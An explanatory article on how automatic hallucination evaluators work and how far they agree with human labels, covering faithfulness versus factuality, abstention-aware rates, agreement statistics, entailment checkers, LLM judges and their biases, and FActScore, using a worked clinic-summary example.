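# Automatic evaluation of hallucination in language models: how the metrics work and how far they can be trusted

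## What counts as a hallucination, and how is an evaluator itself tested?

A hallucination is content in a language model's output that the model's source does not support or that is false about the world. Language models generate text by predicting likely continuations, and the text reads just as fluently when it has no basis in a source or in fact. Researchers first used the word for machine translations unrelated to the original sentence. It then spread to summaries, answers about general knowledge and, more recently, the actions of AI agents. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace this history and argue that a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" no longer has a clear meaning, because each field brought its own idea of what an output should agree with.

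People can find hallucinations by careful reading, but models produce far more text than people can read. Developers therefore use evaluators, which are automatic methods that label or score an output for hallucination. Some evaluators compare the output with a text the model was given, some look for outside evidence, and some use only signals from the model itself, such as whether it gives the same answer twice. How far any evaluator can be trusted depends on how its makers defined hallucination and how well its verdicts match those of people.

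### Faithfulness and factuality

Suppose we ask a model to summarize this source text: "The Marlow clinic opened in 1998. It treated 4,200 patients in 2024, 12% fewer than in 2023." The model responds: "The Marlow clinic, opened in 1998, treated 4,200 patients in 2024, 12% more than in 2023. It is in Buckinghamshire." The response contains four claims, or short statements that someone can check individually.

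| Claim in the response | Corresponding content of the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 1998 | The same year | Supported |
| It treated 4,200 patients in 2024 | The same figure | Supported |
| That was 12% more than in 2023 | 12% fewer | Contradicted |
| The clinic is in Buckinghamshire | Nothing about location | Absent |

Faithfulness is the agreement of an output with the text, data or tool results that the model received. Factuality is its agreement with the facts of the world. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes faithfulness as adherence to the input and factuality as absolute correctness. An output can have either one without the other. If the clinic opened in 1997 and the source is mistaken, the claim about 1998 is faithful but false. The Buckinghamshire claim is unfaithful because nothing in the source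 supports it, but it may well be true because there is a real town called Marlow in that county, although a clinic could have that name and be elsewhere.

The contrast goes back to work on news summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a summary hallucinated if it had any span of words that the document did not support. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document (the clinic's "12% more"), from extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside it (Buckinghamshire). They called additions that are correct "factual hallucinations". For example, one of their BBC articles covers a London mayoral race without giving the year, and the journalist's one-sentence summary correctly adds "2016". Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions where they improve a summary. Few would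 have qualified at the time, since more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong, but their systems were far weaker than current models, so that proportion may not hold today.

Liu and colleagues disagree with this tradition about the Buckinghamshire claim. They argue that every definition of hallucination presupposes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view of that world available to the model, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Given those choices, each claim is true, false or, if the reference does not settle it, unknown. An output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false. With the source text as the reference, the clinic response therefore has one hallucinated claim under their definition and two under the older one.

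Their opening example shows that whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the reference used to check it. A model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher would probably mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would mark it correct.

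*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes a more radical position, treating factuality as a separate subject from hallucination. It reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Suppose a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers "Tokyo". The answer is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. Now suppose the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" would be factually correct but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

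The line is worth drawing there because the remedies differ. Fresher information would fix the Tokyo answer, but teaching the model to hold back would not supply it. However, outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia, or else ask about things that do not exist and so cannot be in it. An evaluator can usually obtain the input and some evidence about the world. For measurement, it therefore makes sense to use "hallucination" broadly, for both faithfulness and factuality errors, and to state each time which reference the evaluator used.

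### Other errors, and declining to answer

Hallucinations are only some of the things that go wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat them as a special case of error, the plausible falsehood, and leave out such things as misspellings. Liu and colleagues also exclude bad plans and ignored instructions. If an agent tries to press a "Submit" button on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", it has assumed something false about the page, and that is a hallucination. If it represents the page correctly and presses the wrong button, it has planned badly. (Judging a whole run of such steps raises problems of its own.)

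The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) follows an earlier taxonomy that classifies failures to follow instructions as faithfulness errors, so a full paragraph given in place of a one-sentence summary counts as a hallucination. Under the definitions above, it does not count if the source supports every claim in the paragraph. Omissions do not count either. Leaving out the fall in patient numbers would have made the clinic summary less useful, but it would not have introduced an unsupported claim.

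A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. An abstention asserts nothing about the question, so it cannot be a hallucination, but it is not a correct answer either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most leaderboards grade abstentions as incorrect, which makes guessing the better strategy for a model that is unsure. Figures from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) show this effect for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

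When abstention is counted as a separate outcome, the hallucination rate depends on which questions are in the denominator. The two models hallucinated on 75% and 26% of all questions. Among the questions they attempted, the rates were about 76% and 54%, so the gap was less than half as large. Among the questions they did not answer correctly, including those they declined to answer, the rates were about 99% and 33%.

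Published benchmarks do use that last denominator, or one close to it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For a question whose answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. They then divide the incorrect answers by everything except the correct ones:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

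On this measure GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 81% with an accuracy of 39%. The formula applies only to the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model answered about 49% of all questions falsely (81% of 61%), not the four in five that a reader could easily assume. The score measures how often the model bluffs when it lacks the answer, which is useful to know but differs from how often it gives a false answer across all questions.

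*MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests memory in health-care agents, uses a similar denominator. Its hallucination rate is the share of incorrect responses in which the model gave a confident, unsupported answer instead of declining. It detects refusals by searching for common phrases, so it could count a refusal in unusual wording as a hallucination. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests knowledge of people, places and other entities. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched its reference descriptions in 38.80% of responses, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%. The rates differ because Llama abstained more often, in about 31% of responses by subtraction, compared with under 3% for Gemma.

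### What the evaluator judges

An evaluator also needs a unit. It can judge a whole response, each sentence, each claim or a span of words, and the choice changes the hallucination rate for the clinic summary. If one bad claim is enough to count the whole response as hallucinated, the rate is 100%. By sentence it is also 100%, since the first sentence contains the false trend and the second contains Buckinghamshire. By claim it is 50%, or 25% if only contradictions count. By span it depends on how much text the annotator marks. Marking only "more" and "Buckinghamshire" covers 2 of the 20 words, while marking "12% more than in 2023" and the whole second sentence covers 9.

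Judging a response as a whole works well for short answers but poorly for long ones, because every added sentence is another chance for an error, and a page with one error gets the same label as a page that is entirely made up. Judging each claim separately gives more detail, but a person or program has to extract the claims first. Kalai and colleagues name responses with several vague claims as one of the obstacles to defining and measuring hallucination, and their theory avoids this problem by working with an abstract set of errors.

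Liu and colleagues leave the extraction of claims to whoever designs the evaluation, but warn that it should preserve degrees of confidence. If the model had written that the clinic is "probably" in Buckinghamshire, an extractor that dropped the adverb would attribute to it a claim it never made. Marking spans avoids rewriting the text and shows readers exactly where the hallucination is, but people may disagree about where a span starts and ends. RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, has word-level human labels. For that reason, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it as a standard for hallucination relative to a given text.

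### Testing an evaluator against people

Researchers test an evaluator by running it on outputs that people have already labeled and comparing its verdicts with the human labels, which serve as the standard. Maynez and colleagues built one such standard from 500 sampled news articles, each with four summaries from models and one from a journalist. Three trained annotators examined each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs. They completed two pilot rounds, were strictly instructed to ignore the general quality of the writing, and marked each unsupported span as intrinsic or extrinsic.

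Human labels depend on how the annotators' instructions define hallucination. If an evaluator flags Buckinghamshire, the same flag is counted as correct under a guideline that covers anything unsupported and as an error under one that covers only contradictions.

Most of the measures of agreement come from counting four kinds of case. Take "hallucinated" as the thing to detect:

- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly hallucinated items that the evaluator flags.
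- **Specificity** is the share of clean items that it leaves alone.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the mean of recall and specificity, so a program that flags everything gets 50%, however the items divide.

Some papers treat "supported" as the positive class instead. This swaps recall and specificity and changes precision, so the convention is worth checking before comparing two tables.

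An evaluator's precision depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set. An evaluator with 90% recall and 90% specificity has 90% precision on a set that is half hallucinated. If only 50 of 1,000 items are hallucinated, it catches 45 of them but also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 clean ones, so its precision drops to 32%.

Many evaluators return a score instead of a verdict, and the user picks the threshold above which an item counts as hallucinated. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how good these scores are without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

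Suppose an evaluator scores the clinic claims 0.1 for the opening year, 0.4 for the patient count, 0.3 for the 12% rise and 0.9 for Buckinghamshire. Human labels count the last two as hallucinated. There are four pairs of one hallucinated and one clean claim, and the evaluator orders three of them correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Its one mistake is to score the patient count above the 12% rise. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags only Buckinghamshire, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises recall to 100% but cuts precision to 67%. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so it can't be used to choose between them.

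The simplest statistic, the percentage of items on which evaluator and human agree, misleads badly when one label dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement exceeds what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement, and negative when two raters agree less often than chance would have them do. Here is a case with 100 items, of which the human and the evaluator each call 95 hallucinated:

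| | Evaluator: hallucinated | Evaluator: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: hallucinated** | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| **Human: clean** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 91 + 1 = 92 of the 100 items, but chance could account for most of that agreement. If each rater labeled items "hallucinated" at random 95% of the time, both would choose "hallucinated" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of items and "clean" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

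The same table gives a recall and a precision of 96%, a specificity of 20% and a balanced accuracy of 58%. The evaluator wrongly flags 80% of clean items, which the high overall agreement hides. A program that labelled every item "hallucinated" would agree with the human on 95 items, three more than this evaluator, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of items. If the human and the evaluator each called 50 of the 100 items hallucinated and still agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.84. Kappa on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of kappa on another, and statisticians disagree about what value counts as good.

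Agreement between annotators is a useful yardstick for an evaluator. Researchers measure it with Cohen's kappa for two annotators and related statistics such as Fleiss' kappa for more. If trained annotators who have read the same guideline often disagree about claims, an evaluator that disagrees with one of them about as often may be doing as well as the labels can measure.

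## How do evaluators check an answer against a text they are given?

When a language model summarizes a document or answers a question from retrieved pages, an evaluator can compare the output with that source. This comparison measures faithfulness, not factuality. Early evaluators counted shared words. Later ones compared word meanings, generated questions, or tested whether the source implies the output. Many developers now give both texts to another language model and ask it to judge whether the output is faithful.

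### Counting shared words

ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004, measures how much of a human-written summary reappears in a machine's summary. To check faithfulness instead, researchers can put the source text in place of the human summary. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then computes:

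precision = words in the LCS / words in the response

recall = words in the LCS / words in the source

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The clinic response has 20 words and the source has 17. Fifteen words match in order, which is everything in the response except "more" and "It is in Buckinghamshire". Precision is 75%, recall is 88% and F1 is 0.81. If the response had correctly said "fewer" instead of "more", 16 words would match and F1 would rise only to 0.86, even though the wrong word reverses the meaning of the sentence.

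Faithful paraphrases score much lower. The source fully supports "Patient numbers at the Marlow clinic fell by 12% in 2024, to 4,200", but only five of the sentence's 13 words match the source in order, so its F1 is 0.33. Any threshold high enough to reject the false trend would also reject this sentence.

ROUGE is now rarely used to test for hallucination. It is still a quick way to check whether a summary covers the same material as a reference summary, and some researchers use it to label data for other detectors.

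### Comparing word meanings

BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) is designed to give credit for paraphrases. In the paper's example, the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". BLEU, an older word-matching score, ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) according to its context. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. Each token in one text is matched with the most similar token in the other:

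precision = average, over tokens in the output, of the highest similarity to any reference token

recall = average, over tokens in the reference, of the highest similarity to any output token

The two combine into F1 as before. The method may barely penalize swapping "fewer" for "more", because the two words appear in similar contexts and their embeddings therefore tend to be similar. If their similarity were 0.8 and each word were one token, replacing a perfectly matched "fewer" with "more" would lower the precision of the 20-word clinic response by about 0.01. "Buckinghamshire" has no real counterpart in the source, but it still gets partial credit because the method always uses the closest token.

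Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. It would increase the influence of "Buckinghamshire" and further reduce that of the false trend, which depends on the common word "more".

Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues average the scores of a million pairs of random sentences, call the result b, and rescale each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.67. Rescaling spreads the scores out but leaves their order unchanged, so it does not help separate true claims from false ones.

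Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions, where the main question is whether two sentences mean roughly the same thing. It remains useful for that, but similarity is a poor measure of faithfulness. For example, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, noticed that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. A version of BERTScore that compares answers with the supplied knowledge gave these responses low scores because they had little in common with the source, even though declining to answer is not hallucination. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave them better scores.

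### Asking questions of both texts

Question-based evaluators break the output into smaller checks. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, built one for chatbots that answer from a supplied passage. It works as follows:

1. A language tool marks the names and noun phrases in the response.
2. A model writes questions to which those phrases are the answers.
3. A second model answers each question from the response. Q² discards the question if the answer differs from the original phrase.
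4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the source, or returns "no answer".
5. Q² compares the two answers and averages the results.

Q² gives identical answers a score of 1. If the answers differ, an entailment checker, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, compares them with the question attached. This lets "LA" match "Los Angeles". The score is 1 if the source's answer implies the response's answer, 0 if they conflict or the source has no answer, and otherwise their word overlap. If no question survives step 3, Q² runs an entailment check on the whole response instead.

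Here are four questions that a system like Q² might ask about the clinic:

| Phrase in the response | Question | Answer from the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | When did the Marlow clinic open? | 1998 | 1 |
| 4,200 patients | How many patients did the clinic treat in 2024? | 4,200 | 1 |
| 12% | By how much did patient numbers rise from 2023? | 12%, or no answer | 1 or 0 |
| Buckinghamshire | Where is the Marlow clinic? | No answer | 0 |

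Q² catches the Buckinghamshire error but can miss the false rise. It asks no question about the word "more", which is neither a name nor a noun phrase, and its question about "12%" assumes that the rise happened. If the answering model still returns "12%", the response scores 0.75 and the false rise goes undetected. If the model finds no rise in the source, the score drops to 0.5, but only because Q² marks the correct number as wrong.

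Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, showed that both problems are common. About 26% of the erroneous tokens in their test summaries were outside names and noun phrases, so question-based methods did not check them. Errors in the summary also carried over into the questions. For example, one summary wrongly added "for the past 15 years" to the statement that a man had been collecting matchbox labels. The question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" has no answer in the article, so the evaluator could mark "matchbox labels" as the error, even though that part was correct.

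For one set of faulty one-sentence news summaries, 93% of the questions generated by QAFactEval, a strong question-based system, contained unsupported material copied from the summary. Another system, QuestEval, generated shorter questions, and 45% of them contained such material, but short questions can leave out details needed to find the answer. Having people write the questions did not solve the problem.

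Kamoi and colleagues also tried a simple alternative that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that does not appear in the source. It located errors better than either question-based system. On the clinic response it would flag "Buckinghamshire" and, if it classed "more" as an adjective, the false trend. If the source were longer, however, "more" would almost certainly appear somewhere in it, and the method would miss the false trend.

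The results from Honovich and colleagues also show how the errors of several models add up. For one chatbot, 55% of the questions about unfaithful replies had no answer in the source, as intended. But 15% of the questions about faithful replies also had no answer there, and each of these lowered the score of a good reply. Question-based methods now serve mainly as baselines for newer evaluators, as Q² does in the tests by Kulkarni and colleagues.

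### Testing whether the source implies the output

An entailment checker takes a premise and a hypothesis and gives the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. These three outcomes correspond to the verdicts we gave the clinic claims by hand (supported, contradicted and absent), so a perfect checker would give all four claims the same verdicts.

Researchers first trained checkers on pairs of single sentences, and the checkers then did badly on whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example in which a checker puts a 0.91 probability on an article implying a three-sentence summary, although the article does not support the last sentence. Their remedy was to compare every sentence of the article with every sentence of the summary. These are the resulting probabilities:

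| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article sentence 1** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Article sentence 2** | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Article sentence 3** | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| **Article sentence 4** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest value** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, which is the best support any article sentence gives, and averages the three values to get 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

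Averaging makes one error count for less in a longer summary. Nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would average 0.89. The lowest sentence score is more useful than the mean for someone who wants to catch every error.

Taking the highest value also means that a single mistaken probability can make an unsupported sentence look supported, and this is more likely with a longer article. A second version of SummaC therefore uses every value in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns those counts into a score.

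Comparing sentence pairs also causes a problem for the clinic response. Its first sentence combines the opening year from one source sentence with the patient figures from the other, so neither source sentence implies all of it. SummaC would therefore probably give it a low score, even if we made it faithful by correcting "more" to "fewer". Laban and colleagues anticipated this problem and found that blocks of two source sentences worked about as well as single ones. Here a two-sentence block would hold the whole source. We could also split the response into its four claims, each of which can be checked against one source sentence, except for working out what "it" refers to.

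### How checkers get their training data

Training a checker takes many examples of supported and unsupported text. Human labels are expensive, so researchers have found ways to generate labeled examples without them. The FactCC project altered sentences from news articles by rule. Paraphrasing kept a sentence consistent with its article, while negating it or swapping a number made it inconsistent. This produced a million training pairs, and SummaC's trained layer used 10,000 of them. But rules produce a limited range of errors. In the SummaC experiments, FactCC's own classifier did well on FactCC's test set but ranked near the bottom on two other collections of summaries.

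AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws on a wider range of material. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it converts data from seven tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection, into 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim. For question answering, one model rewrites each question and its correct answer as a statement, which becomes a supported claim. To produce unsupported claims, another model reads the passage with the correct answer hidden and invents a replacement.

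The invented answer was often the correct one, or close to it, so the training data labeled some true claims as false. Wang and colleagues removed invented answers that were too similar to the real ones and made other repairs. Their version, LIM-RA, was trained on about a tenth as much data and did better on average on all four of their benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also found that AlignScore handled small differences in spelling and number formatting poorly. Given a source with "about 2,000 ft", it scored a claim with "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and the same claim with "2000 ft" at 0.02. It gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". They added training examples in which "100" was changed to "one hundred", which should pass, or to "101", which should fail. The resulting model, LIM-RA, scored the "2000 ft" claim at 0.86 and the misspelled name at 0.44, though the second score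 is hard to interpret without a threshold.

*MiniCheck* (2024) had GPT-4 follow a structured procedure to write training examples with realistic factual errors. A smaller model trained on these examples learned to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences, as the first sentence of the clinic response requires. The best version has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy on the benchmark released with it, at a cost 400 times lower. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result does not show that a checker of that size can match current judges.

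HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, belongs to the same group. It gives an output a score between 0 and 1 for how well the source supports it. Its developer, the software company Vectara, has used it to rank language models on a public leaderboard by how often their summaries contain unsupported material.

### Long sources

Many small checkers can read only a few hundred tokens at once. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these. The clinic source fits easily into one chunk, so combining its two sentences is no longer a problem. But in a 50-page annual report, the opening year could be on page 2 and the patient figures on page 40, so no chunk would support a sentence that used both.

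Long passages can also spoil the training data. If a checker cuts off a passage before the sentence that supports a claim, it trains on an example labeled "supported" that no longer contains the evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only examples with fewer than 512 tokens of context.

Splitting the output into single claims reduces the problem, because the evidence for each claim is more likely to be in one place. It does not help with claims that depend on the whole document, such as "the report never mentions staffing", which an evaluator can confirm only by examining all the chunks together.

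### Asking another language model

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to act as the evaluator. It needs no special training, and current models can read sources far longer than 350 tokens. A typical prompt contains a definition of the error, the source, the response and instructions for formatting the verdict. Developers may add a few solved examples or ask the judge to reason before it answers.

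The definition matters as much for a judge as for human annotators. The judge should report Buckinghamshire only if the prompt covers unsupported claims as well as contradictions. If the prompt just says "check for hallucinations", the judge may not apply the same definition every time.

Developers can ask for a verdict in several forms.

**Grading against a known answer.** For short factual questions, the prompt contains the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and the judge labels the response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Suppose the question is how the clinic's patient numbers changed in 2024 and the known answer is "fell by 12%". "They rose by 12%" is incorrect, and "I don't have that information" is not attempted. "They fell by about an eighth" and "They fell, but I don't know by how much" are harder to label, so the prompt needs rules for rounding and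 incomplete answers, or a fourth category like the "partially correct" one in *AA-Omniscience*. The judge mostly has to recognize equivalent answers, which is much easier than checking a long summary.

A rubric lists separate criteria, such as "gives the correct direction of the change" and "adds no location that isn't in the text". The judge marks each criterion, so developers can see which ones a response failed. Specific criteria only cover errors that the rubric's writer thought of, so the rubric should also include a general criterion about unsupported claims.

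To **mark spans**, the judge copies out the unsupported words, and a program finds and highlights them in the response. In the clinic example, the judge should return "12% more than in 2023" and "It is in Buckinghamshire". If the judge changes the wording, the program may not find the span, so developers should check that each quotation appears in the response.

Several judges can vote on the same response, with the majority deciding. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If they all fail on the same items, voting gains nothing. Language models learn from overlapping data and may make the same mistakes, so judges from different developers are a better choice than three copies of one model. A vote can also combine different methods. Kulkarni and colleagues combined GPT-4 with four other evaluators, including BERTScore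 and Q², and the combination came a close second to GPT-4 alone in average agreement with human labels.

Judges can also explain their verdicts, which helps anyone who has to check them, but a correct verdict may come with a wrong explanation. For *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), an annotator examined more than 3,600 explanations from 16 models. Only three models explained the errors correctly more than half the time. In one case, a summary mistakenly called Mary Berry "he". Anthropic's Claude v1.3 identified the pronoun but also wrongly objected to the statement that she had cited loyalty to the BBC, which was in the article. All 16 models are long out of date, but the test is still worth running on new ones, especially if someone plans to use the explanations to correct the text.

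### Where judges go wrong

Judges make ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence in the source, and systematic ones, which are worse for comparing models because they do not average out.

A judge can show self-preference, the tendency to give higher ratings to its own output. *The Silent Judge* (2025) links this to research in which models could recognize their own style and content. Self-preference matters when a developer uses one of its own models to rank its products against those of competitors. The effect is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge's own text may get a higher rating simply by being better.

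A judge may score its own family of models higher because it is biased or because those models write better summaries. Human labels let us separate these explanations. We can take only the responses that people marked as hallucinated and compare the share that the judge passes for its own family with the share it passes for others. If the errors are about equally hard to spot, a higher share for its own family would be evidence of bias, whichever model writes better summaries overall.

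Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, whatever their quality, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists this among their known biases. When judges check for hallucination, this bias favors the answers that are more likely to contain an error. Judging each claim separately removes most of the influence of length, because the judge no longer sees how long the full answer was.

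When a judge compares two answers, their order also affects the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) summarizes studies in which judges favored the first answer, while *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* describes a preference for the first or the last. Developers can run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

Much of the research on bias studies judges that choose the better of two answers. A judge that checks one answer against a source has a narrower task, with no second answer to favor, and the source limits how much style can affect the verdict. I therefore expect these biases to be weaker in faithfulness checks, but this is a guess until someone measures them there.

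Irrelevant details in the prompt can also change the verdict. *The Silent Judge* found that two judges were more likely to choose an answer labelled "New", although the label has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Prompts should therefore leave out model names, dates and anything else the judge does not need.

The wording of the instructions can matter even more. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 150 news examples, most of them with a planted error. Its balanced accuracy was 91.3% with a plain description of the task, but fell to 66.3% when the prompt told it to act as a journalist checking facts before publication. Current models may be less sensitive to wording, but a developer who changes the prompt should still retest the judge on labeled examples.

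Changing the judge has a similar effect. In the same experiment, with the same plain prompts, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 scored 74.5%, 82.3% and 91.3%. A company that switched from one to the next would have seen its measured hallucination rate change even if the product it was testing had stayed the same. Providers also retire old models, so the original judge may no longer be available. The safest course is to record the exact version, keep the old responses and grade them again with the new judge before comparing rates.

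### Cost and speed

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues timed several of the older methods on 503 news articles, which averaged 33 sentences, using a single graphics processor:

| Evaluator | What it does | Articles per minute |
|---|---|---|
| NER-Overlap | Looks for names in the summary that are missing from the article | 55,900 |
| MNLI-doc | Runs one entailment check on the whole article | 6,200 |
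| SummaC, simpler version | Runs an entailment check on every pair of sentences | 435 |
| QuestEval | Generates and answers questions | 22.7 |

The speeds date from 2021 and would be higher on current hardware, but the reasons for the gaps remain. SummaC has to run its checker on about 100 sentence pairs for a three-sentence summary of a 33-sentence article. QuestEval took about 19 times as long as SummaC because it has to generate text as well as classify it.

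The cost of an LLM judge depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. Suppose a response contains 20 claims and its source is 10,000 tokens long. The judge reads the source once if it checks all the claims in one call, but 20 times, for a total of 200,000 tokens, if it checks each claim in a separate call. Some providers charge less for repeated text. Asking for reasoning or using several judges raises the cost further.

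Small entailment checkers are therefore still useful for screening large volumes of output or checking answers before users see them. LLM judges suit smaller evaluations, complicated claims and cases that need an explanation. A developer can also combine the two by accepting the small checker's verdict when its score is very high or very low and sending the rest to a judge. This saves money, but the checker's most confident mistakes never reach the judge. With AlignScore as the first stage, the incorrect "Mari Louze" would pass at 0.97 and the correct "2000 ft" would fail at 0.02.

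## How do evaluators check claims against the world?

Users who ask for a biography or an explanation of a disease usually supply no text to check the answer against. The evaluator then has to find its own evidence, in an encyclopedia or on the web, and it measures factuality instead of faithfulness. For long answers, the standard method is to split the text into claims, look up evidence for each one, and report the share of claims that the evidence supports.

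### From an answer to a score

Imagine that a model wrote the clinic response from memory, with one more sentence at the end: "The Marlow clinic, opened in 1998, treated 4,200 patients in 2024, 12% more than in 2023. It is in Buckinghamshire. Visitors will love its garden." An evaluator would process it in six steps:

1. **Split the answer.** A language model breaks the text into short claims.
2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** "It is in Buckinghamshire" becomes "The Marlow clinic is in Buckinghamshire", because a search for the original wording would find nothing useful.
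3. **Drop what no one can check.** The remark about the garden is an opinion, so the evaluator ignores it.
4. **Retrieve evidence.** A program sends each claim to a search engine or looks for matching passages in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
5. **Give a verdict.** An entailment checker or an LLM judge compares the claim with the evidence.
6. **Aggregate the verdicts.** The simplest score is claim precision:

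claim precision = supported claims / all claims checked

If the clinic's address and annual report are online, the evaluator should find support for every claim except the 12% rise. Claim precision is then 75%, and the hallucination rate per claim is 25%. The Buckinghamshire claim counts as correct here, although it was unfaithful when the model had a source text that did not mention a location.

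### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this method in *FActScore*. They checked units smaller than a sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their data mixed supported and unsupported information. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and paid freelance fact-checkers to compare each claim with Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the share of claims in each answer that Wikipedia supports, averaged over all its answers except refusals.

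InstructGPT scored 42.5% on the human labels, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Two annotators labeled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the labels for the three systems.

PerplexityAI's score would rise substantially, to about 85%, if the denominator excluded irrelevant claims. Annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant when, for example, a system described the actor William Estes after a question about John Estes.

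Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the process. InstructGPT splits the text into claims, a retriever finds five passages on the person's Wikipedia page, and another model uses them to decide whether each claim is true. Retrieval was essential. When ChatGPT judged claims without the retrieved passages, it scored its own biographies at 90.1%, more than 30 points too high.

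The paper reports an error below 2%, but no single version of the evaluator was that accurate for all three systems. These are the scores from the human labels and from the two versions that Min and colleagues recommend:

| Who gave the verdicts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
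| A small LLaMA model with retrieval and a word-probability test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

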